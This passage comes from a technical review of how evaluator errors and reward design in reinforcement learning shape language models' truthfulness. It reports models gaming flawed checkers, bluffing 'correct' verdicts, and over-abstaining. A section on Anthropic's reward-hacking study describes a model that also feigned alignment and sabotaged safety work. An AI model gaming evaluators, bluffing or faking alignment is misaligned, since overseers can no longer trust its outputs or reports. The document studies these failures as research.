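| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
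| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, training switched from improving the model to making it worse when J fell below about 0. Training with an evaluator only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false acceptances did more damage than false rejections, and the equation helps explain why. At the model's starting accuracy of 13%, a test that accepts 70% of wrong programs gives most of its rewards to wrong programs, which makes σ large. A test that rejects 70% of correct programs gives few rewards, but only to correct programs, and J/σ is about 2.3 times as large. The advantage reverses once the model gets most answers right, because false rejections then account for most of the noise. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the model already is to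 tell which kind of error is worse.

The experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the scores still apart. Rad and colleagues don't say where the scores would have ended up. Their theory also makes a different prediction if training penalises drift from the original model. The penalty and the reward then balance at a point that depends on J, so a worse evaluator leaves a permanently higher share of wrong answers.

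Models also differ in how much evaluator error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such error in this kind of training. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths benchmark when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, although J was still 0.4.

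### Errors that a model can learn

The experiments so far reverse verdicts at random, independently each time a problem comes up. Suppose training returns to a problem 20 times and each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that most of the 20 are wrong is about 1 in 1,800, so the errors largely average out. But a real test that misses a bug will miss it all 20 times. If the error also depends on something the model can control, such as a phrase or a format, the model can learn to trigger the error. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes concerns errors of this kind.

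*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. The researchers trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a program that could check every answer exactly, and planted one flaw at a time in that program. The table shows the percentage of new problems of the same type that each trained model answered correctly. Before this training, the models got 21% and 16% right under the sampling settings used in training.

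| Error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

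Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the evaluator rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. Systematic false acceptances were much worse. When the evaluator counted near misses as correct, almost all of the models' wrong answers were soon near misses. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, so J was close to zero and learning stalled.

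The two keywords had such different effects because the models gave a different kind of answer with each. A model that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, usually correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases and found that the effect depended most on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse, while those that tended to appear in right answers kept the model's performance mediocre.

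A low rate of false acceptances before training offers little protection against total collapse, because the model can learn to produce the answers that the evaluator wrongly accepts. In another test, the evaluator accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of accepted errors but made the trained models worse. The result also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow requests) never wrote "python" during training, so the evaluator's flaw involving that word had no effect on it.

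Randomness can make a systematic flaw harmless. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect evaluator. Using a correct evaluator on one training step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

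Language models that act as evaluators make systematic errors too. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter evaluator, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when training used the actual tests. With a 4-billion-parameter evaluator, the best score was 0.704, reached early in training. After that, the evaluator's scores kept rising while the model's real performance fell to 0.652, the usual sign of over-optimisation. Both evaluators recognised over 90% of the passes, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. Each evaluator was used in only one run and judged programs from a different model, so we can't tell from the experiment which errors hurt performance.

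### Flaws in real tests and answer keys

Experiments with planted flaws show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the flaws that MBPP's own tests already have. Wrong programs can pass MBPP's three tests per problem, so another project has added about a hundred more for each problem. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding some copies for passing the original tests and others for passing the additional ones. Zhang then used the additional tests to score every copy on held-out problems.

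The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but made almost no difference to real ability. The models trained with the stronger tests ended only 0.2 points ahead, and with 95% confidence the true gap is no more than about 0.75 points. Zhang's audit confirmed bugs in 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, so the small gap can't be explained by the disputed programs being correct. The rest included cases where the stronger tests were at fault.

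The model didn't learn to exploit these false acceptances. They made up the same share of the programs at the end of training as at the beginning, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. GRPO would produce this pattern if right and wrong programs both pass, as the answers 1869 and 1859 did in the canal example. The wrong programs also had little in common, so a model couldn't exploit them with a single trick. Two other model families gave similar results, but all three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhang leaves open whether exploitation would grow with larger models or longer training.

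A developer can find such flaws before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Wrong answer keys seem to do more harm than weak tests. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. A likely reason is that a weak test still rewards right answers, whereas with a wrong key the model has to get the question wrong to earn its reward.

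### Spurious rewards

An evaluator with J = 0 carries no information, so training against it should teach nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an apparent counterexample in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

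Zhu and Kang challenged the result for wrong answers. They checked 20 answers labelled incorrect and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised the same answer in a different form. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the data. Training on the remaining answers, which were truly wrong, left MATH-500 accuracy 9 points lower than training on correct ones. That accuracy was about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

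The correction doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on the answer key. Even after training with truly wrong answers, the model did better than the untrained model when each had a single attempt at a problem, but it solved fewer problems when each had several. Zhu and Kang have therefore shown that wrong answers make training less effective, but not why a useless reward can raise a score.

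*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to the cap on changes to a word's probability. The cap is relative, for example 20% per step, so a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a word at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its cap. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, so the cap's uneven effect results in a net push towards what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the details. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that this effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too.

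Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 55% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. On a newer benchmark where accuracy rose slightly, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that answers to the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so those improvements can't have come from information in the rewards.

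Results also depend on the model being trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of the OLMo-2 model the same answers and the same random rewards, and they got different results, so luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain the difference.

The cause is still disputed, but the dispute matters for any claim that an evaluator has made a model more truthful. If random rewards raise the score nearly as much as the evaluator's verdicts do, the verdicts contributed little. A fair test therefore needs a comparison with random rewards, questions newer than the model, and more than one model family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that training should at least beat showing the model a few worked examples. Few studies meet these conditions. Of the 46 in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

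### What else a model learns from exploiting tests

All of these experiments tested models on the kind of task they had trained on. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic examined whether a model that learns to pass flawed tests also behaves differently elsewhere. "Reward hacking" means earning reward without doing the intended task. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating.

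The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious requests, feigned agreement with its developers' aims and tried to sabotage work on AI safety, though nobody had trained it to do any of these things. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed it.

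One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still cheated, but the misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. This suggests that the harm came less from the cheating than from what cheating implied about the model's character. If training rewards an act that the model classes as forbidden, it reinforces forbidden behaviour in general. The persona hypothesis explained the spread of false answers in a similar way. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training.

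Flawed tests may not all have the same effect. Zhang points out that the buggy programs that passed MBPP's tests were honest attempts, unlike the deliberate cheating in Anthropic's study. A model rewarded for an honest error may learn to repeat that error without learning to cheat. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that the danger grows when a model learns to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate goal from doing the task.

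Whether a model gets that far depends partly on its earlier training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers first trained six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance stalled instead. Removing the examples that earned their reward by cheating prevented models from inheriting the behaviour, but this requires a second evaluator to identify them.

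## Rewards that can check only one of two answers

Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what a model learns from a reward with this limitation. For example, a function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1)d, but a bug makes it return a + (n − 2)d. A model judging the function can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, such as a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2. The right result is 9 and the function returns 7, which a checker can confirm by running it. No test can confirm the other possible answer, "correct". A training setup that rewards "correct" unless a test fails will also reward it for every buggy program that the tests miss.

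### Bluffs and attempts

In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, a model bluffs when it answers "correct" on such a program. A bluff always earns b. The model makes an attempt when it answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample. An attempt earns r if the counterexample works and nothing otherwise, so it earns pr on average if the model's counterexamples work with probability p.

They trained with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in a version where an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, without the division by the standard deviation. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the average reward is expected to be (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from each payoff gives

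expected advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

expected advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b).

The mix of answers changes the size of these advantages but not their sign, so training favours attempts when pr/b > 1 and bluffs when pr/b < 1.

Suppose p = 0.7 and b = 0.3, and a group of eight contains two bluffs and six attempts. If r is 0.5, an attempt earns 0.35 on average and a bluff earns 0.3, so pr/b is about 1.17. The expected advantage is then −0.0375 for each bluff and +0.0125 for each attempt. If r is 0.4, an attempt earns 0.28 on average, and the expected advantage becomes +0.015 for each bluff and −0.005 for each attempt. The model then learns to call buggy programs correct, even though it can find a working counterexample 70% of the time.

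The Suez Canal checker gave the same reward for 1859 and 1869. When a reward can check only one of two answers, the true verdict can earn less than the false one, because it has to come with evidence that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Seven conditions

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and asks whether a goal follows from them. A proof certifies "yes", and a complete list of everything that does follow certifies "no". A checker can verify both, but the researchers gave a reward of b for a "yes" without a valid proof, to make it the counterpart of "correct" in the programming task. The puzzles needed proofs two or three levels deep.

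The programming task used short Python functions from the MBPP collection, half of which had a single change that caused a hidden test to fail. The reward was computed without running the hidden tests. A third task used school mathematics and gave a fixed reward for answering "I don't know".

They measured p before reinforcement learning and then trained at different payoffs. They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, or the share of puzzles with the answer "no" that it answered "no". Evans and colleagues would call this truthfulness, since it compares the verdicts with the facts. In mathematics, the measure was the share of problems that the model answered. They counted a run as collapsed if this share ended at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more. Some of the logic models first received extra training, called sharpening, that rewarded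 only valid certificates and so raised p.

| Task and model | p before training | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
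| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, though some code runs with pr/b between 1 and 2 ended undecided. Sharpening also helped, as predicted. When r was 1.39 times b, the three-level logic model survived none of its three runs, while its sharpened version survived all three.

Most of the limits in the table are based on a single run each, and the limits for code are far apart. The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would lower the threshold to about 0.77 for the two-level logic model, but they didn't train that way. Their models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They tested each model on held-out items from the same source as its training items, so the results don't show how a model that has learned to bluff on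 one kind of task would behave on another.

### A checker and a lottery

The researchers compared the checker with a lottery that gave each attempt a reward of r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the certificate was valid. The checker and the lottery had the same expected reward at the start of training.

Honesty fell in all eight runs on the two-level puzzles with pr/b at 0.95. The four runs with the checker recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps, while the four with the lottery ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checker runs survived and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

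The checker rewards only valid certificates, so the model gets better at producing them. In the recovering runs, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought pr/b to about 1.06. Bluffs still had the advantage early on, which made attempts rarer, so a run could recover only if pr/b passed 1 before the model stopped making attempts. The model might also have raised its success rate by attempting only easy puzzles. To test this, the researchers looked up how often the starting model had solved the same puzzles, and found that getting better at solving them accounted for about 11 of the 12 percentage points gained.

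Recovery was possible only just below the threshold. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived, and at 0.80 none did. For the three-level puzzles at 0.92, the researchers simulated training before the runs and recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving 160 steps. None of the three survived that long, although they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

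### The early dip

A typical training set also contains correct programs, for which "correct" is the right answer. Rewarding it there makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov derived an approximate condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o c) / (W_t b).

W_t measures how many buggy programs still get mixed verdicts from the model, and W_o measures the same for correct programs. Only programs with mixed verdicts matter, because a group in which every answer has the same verdict doesn't move the verdict. p̃ is the success rate p, weighted towards the buggy programs with mixed verdicts. c is how much more reward the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. s is how strongly an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another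 buggy program.

For the Qwen model, s was 0.89, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and c equalled b, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of p rather than p̃, honesty rises from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1. As training continues, the model comes to answer "correct" for nearly all the correct programs. W_o and κ then shrink, and the outcome depends on whether pr/b is above or below 1.

In a run between these two values, honesty therefore falls before it rises. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, and had risen to 39% by step 100, when training stopped. A developer who checked at step 30 would have wrongly concluded that the reward could only produce bluffing. The dip was much smaller on the two-level logic puzzles, where honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% and then recovered.

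### The ceiling

Too high a reward for "buggy" pushes the model in the other direction, and it starts to call correct programs buggy. The researchers predicted from measurements before training that this would happen above a pr/b of about 2.2. The table shows each code model's results at the end of training. The held-out set has equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so overall accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the two columns before it.

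| Model | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi | before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| | 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| | 1.25 | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
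| | 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At pr/b = 3, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. A developer who looked only at buggy programs would pick this setting as the best, but overall accuracy was no higher than before training. No setting improved accuracy by as much as 4 points, and each figure comes from one run.

Leaving correct programs out of training avoids the dip, but those programs are what keep the model from calling everything buggy. When the researchers left them out with the Qwen model at 1.25, it called 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

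### Generous, then cut

Since p rises during training with a checker, a model can later tolerate a payoff that would have made it collapse at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose a schedule:

1. Train with the checker at a payoff where pr/b is above 1, so that p rises.
2. Measure p again, and cut r to the intended level once the new p keeps pr/b above 1.

On the three-level puzzles, sharpening served as the generous phase and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then set r to 1.39 times b, so pr/b was 1.07 with the new p and would have been 0.92 with the old one. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. Without the generous phase, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to between 20% and 47% by the end.

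In a single run on the two-level puzzles, the model trained for 100 steps at a pr/b of 3 and then at 0.95, calculated with the original p. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% after the cut. When a lottery replaced the checker during the generous phase, p didn't rise, and honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The researchers didn't try the schedule on code, where the low ceiling leaves little room for a generous phase.

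### What a collapsed model still represents

A collapsed model might have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, or it might only have stopped reporting the difference. The researchers trained a linear probe on the starting model's activations and applied it unchanged to the models after reinforcement learning. In ten collapsed models for the two-level puzzles, the probe had a 92% to 99% chance of scoring a random "yes" puzzle above a random "no" puzzle. These models had therefore kept the distinction, which supports calling their answers bluffs.

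However, the probe's scores for the "no" puzzles had moved towards "yes". With its original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them, in line with the models' own false answers. To use such a probe as a lie detector, a developer would need some freshly labelled puzzles to reset the cutoff.

Like the models that Mallen and colleagues probed, the logic models could solve most of the puzzles before they learned to give false answers.

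### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A reward can also give credit for "I don't know" without checking it, but most grading gives it none. Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem explains why base models make errors, argue that this is why hallucinations persist through later training. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining.

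The later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors than o4-mini, but its accuracy is slightly lower, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

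The classic remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. A model with confidence q in its answer then expects q − (1 − q)L points from giving it, which is positive when

**q > L/(1 + L).**

This is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. At 60% confidence, it loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and at 80% it gains 0.2. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain when errors are serious.

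Chow's rule is equivalent to the pr/b threshold. Adding L to every reward doesn't change any advantage. After this shift, "I don't know" always earns b = L, a right answer earns r = 1 + L, and a wrong answer earns 0, so pr/b exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L).

### When training ends in silence

Chow's rule applies to each question separately, but training doesn't necessarily teach a model to follow it that way. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics task, the starting model got 70.1% of its answers right, so the threshold penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems. With four times the threshold penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy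 rose past the required 75% early enough in training.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same kind of collapse in a maze where an agent could head for a difficult goal or an easy safe square. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. When the safe square's reward was 0.3 or more, a standard method soon produced an agent that always went there. At 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square, and it kept a mix of the two behaviours only at around 0.2. Once nearly every attempt ends at the safe square, the groups of attempts contain almost no successes to learn from, and the updates shrink towards zero.

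Arora and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)),

where c sets how cautious the model should be. A logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so there is still a strong push towards success when success has become rare. They trained language models on mathematics in this way, with an instruction in each problem saying how cautious to be. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the error rate at the most cautious setting was 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for training that rewarded only success. The success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. (With 79.1% errors, it can't have been above 21% to begin with, so abstaining on most problems was the right policy.)

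*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a further problem with standard GRPO. If seven of eight answers are "I don't know", the remaining answer earns 1 if it is right and −L if it is wrong. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer's advantage is +2.65 or −2.65 regardless of L, so a developer who sets a penalty of 9 to require 90% confidence gets the effect of a penalty of 1.

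*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### TruthRL's three-level reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest such reward, which is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group of n responses contains C correct answers and W wrong ones, its average reward is (C − W)/n. Abstaining therefore has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is Chow's rule at 50%, applied to each question separately. With a two-level reward, abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1, so training does not favor one over the other.

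The researchers trained models only on CRAG's factual questions, then tested them on three other sets of factual questions and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which received retrieved documents with the factual questions. The percentages are shares of all questions, and the model abstained on the rest.

| Test questions | Wrong, before → after | Correct, before → after |
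|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.5% → 19.4% | 48.8% → 56.6% |
| NaturalQuestions | 50.7% → 24.9% | 44.9% → 53.7% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% → 14.9% | 44.6% → 52.3% |
| MuSiQue | 73.0% → 15.9% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| GSM8K | 16.3% → 12.7% | 83.0% → 84.6% |

Training with the two-level reward gave slightly more correct answers on CRAG, 60.3%, but twice as many wrong ones, 39.5%, and almost no abstentions.

Without documents, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, started with only 39% of its CRAG answers correct. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right, although its starting average would have predicted that it would learn to abstain on everything. The average success rate doesn't always predict the outcome, since a model can keep answering the questions it usually gets right.

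The evaluator's accuracy mattered a lot. Wei and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers in training. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. They say the language model was better at recognising partly correct answers. False rejections would produce this result by lowering the share of answers that earn the reward. If a model is right 60% of the time but the checker rejects a third of its right answers, only 40% earn the reward, and abstaining looks better. False acceptances encourage guessing. If a model is right 30% of the time and the evaluator accepts 40% of its wrong answers, 58% of its answers earn the reward.

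### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, a developer can have the model state a confidence, q, with each answer and reward it for being well calibrated. One method that Arora and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = correct − (correct − q)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a forecast. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore earns more by being accurate as well as by being frank about its doubts.

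Rewarding calibration alone can lead a model to give wrong answers. Without the first term, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero when p is either 1 or 0. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. This probably explains why, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the Brier score alone reduced accuracy from 31% to below 1%, with almost perfect calibration. Rewarding only correctness raised accuracy to 44%, but the stated confidence was off by 46 percentage points on average. The best of the variants tested reached 72% accuracy with a calibration error of 6 points.

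A model's stated confidence prevents falsehoods only if someone sets a cutoff below which the model must not answer. Arora and colleagues compared their method with RLCR plus a cutoff on two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their method gave more correct answers and fewer errors.

### Does abstention carry over to new subjects?

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that abstention learned on one set of factual questions carries over to others. The evidence that it carries over to a different subject is weaker. On the math problems in GSM8K, their model abstained only 2.7% of the time, up from 0.7%, so there were few abstentions to judge.

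Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often on new inputs. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught the model to say "I don't know" when all of them were wrong. On GSM8K, this model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before the fine-tuning. Its error rate of 6.4% was the lowest of any method they tried there.

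Other studies found that abstention carried over poorly. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions about time and found that abstention was hard to transfer to other subjects, and that reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work with similar results for instruction tuning. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), tests on AbstentionBench, a varied collection of unanswerable questions, showed that fine-tuning for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining.

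A developer can instead have a separate component decide when to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. It released answers to 30.9% of trivia questions, with an error rate of 14.5%. A filter based on the model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. The researchers also tried changes to reinforcement learning, which brought no consistent gains, and they consider reliable abstention across different sets of questions unsolved.

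## How the decoding rule changes truthfulness

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained changed which answers users saw without changing the model that generated them. A decoding rule has a similar effect. A trained model produces only probabilities for the next word, so how often its answers are truthful depends on the rule a developer chooses for turning those probabilities into answers.

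### Greedy decoding, temperature and nucleus sampling

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Suez Canal opened in" and assigns a probability of 50% to 1869, 30% to 1859 and 20% to 1875. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so the model always gives the correct year, 1869. Plain sampling picks each word with the probability the model assigns it, so the model is right half the time.

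Temperature, t, makes sampling more or less random. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_t(word) = P(word)^(1/t) / (sum of P(w)^(1/t) over all words w).

At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before rescaling, and rescaling gives 1869 a probability of 66%. At a temperature of 2, its probability is 42%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

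Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.75, it keeps 1869 and 1859, whose probabilities total 80%. The probability of the right year then rises from 50% to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%.

On another question, the model might favour a popular misconception, giving it a probability of 50%, the truth 30% and another falsehood 20%. The table shows the chance of a true answer to each question.

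| Decoding rule | Truth is likeliest (50%) | Misconception is likeliest (truth 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 66% | 24% |
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Temperature 2 | 42% | 32% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.75 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Low temperatures favour the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is true. If 80% of a model's questions are like the canal question and the rest are like the other one, greedy decoding gives 80% true answers and plain sampling gives 46%. If only 30% are like the canal question, greedy decoding gives 30% and sampling gives 36%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, points out that a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't prevent hallucinations that come from missing, outdated or wrong information in the model.

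### Training at one temperature, use at another

Developers usually train with sampling because reinforcement learning needs different answers to compare. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) explains that raising the temperature during training exposes the model to different lines of reasoning, whereas raising it after training only changes the probabilities the model samples from.

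Keeping the training temperature near 1 also matters because the usual updates assume the answers come from the same probabilities that training is adjusting. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would write 1875 about 10% of the time instead of 20%, so a correct update would have to give each 1875 almost twice the weight. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) warns that such corrections can vary wildly when the temperature is far from 1, and that the mismatch can make training unstable.

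A developer may well lower the temperature after training, because someone who looks up a date wants the same right answer every time. Tests during training can also use a different decoding rule from the training itself. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sampled training answers with p = 0.95 and validation answers with p = 0.7, to make the validation scores less noisy. With these settings and the same parameters, the model in the canal example would be right 50% of the time in training and 62.5% of the time in validation.

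Training can also improve a model under one decoding rule but not another. Suppose it raises the probability of the true answer to the second question from 30% to 45%, while the misconception stays at 50%. Sampling now gives the true answer 1.5 times as often, but greedy decoding still never gives it. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) warns against using greedy accuracy to estimate how much probability a model puts on wrong answers. Two models can differ enormously in that probability and still give the same greedy answers. A held-out test should therefore use the decoding rule that users will get.

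### Measured effects of temperature

Between 0 and 1, temperature makes little difference to most recent models. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. For the four models they tested at both 0 and 1, the share of answers that gave every documented version and no wrong one changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models' scores changed by at most 0.01 to 0.02, although Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Temperature probably matters little because most models put nearly all the probability on one answer. If the right year has 98% and two others have 1% each, greedy decoding can improve on sampling by only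 two points.

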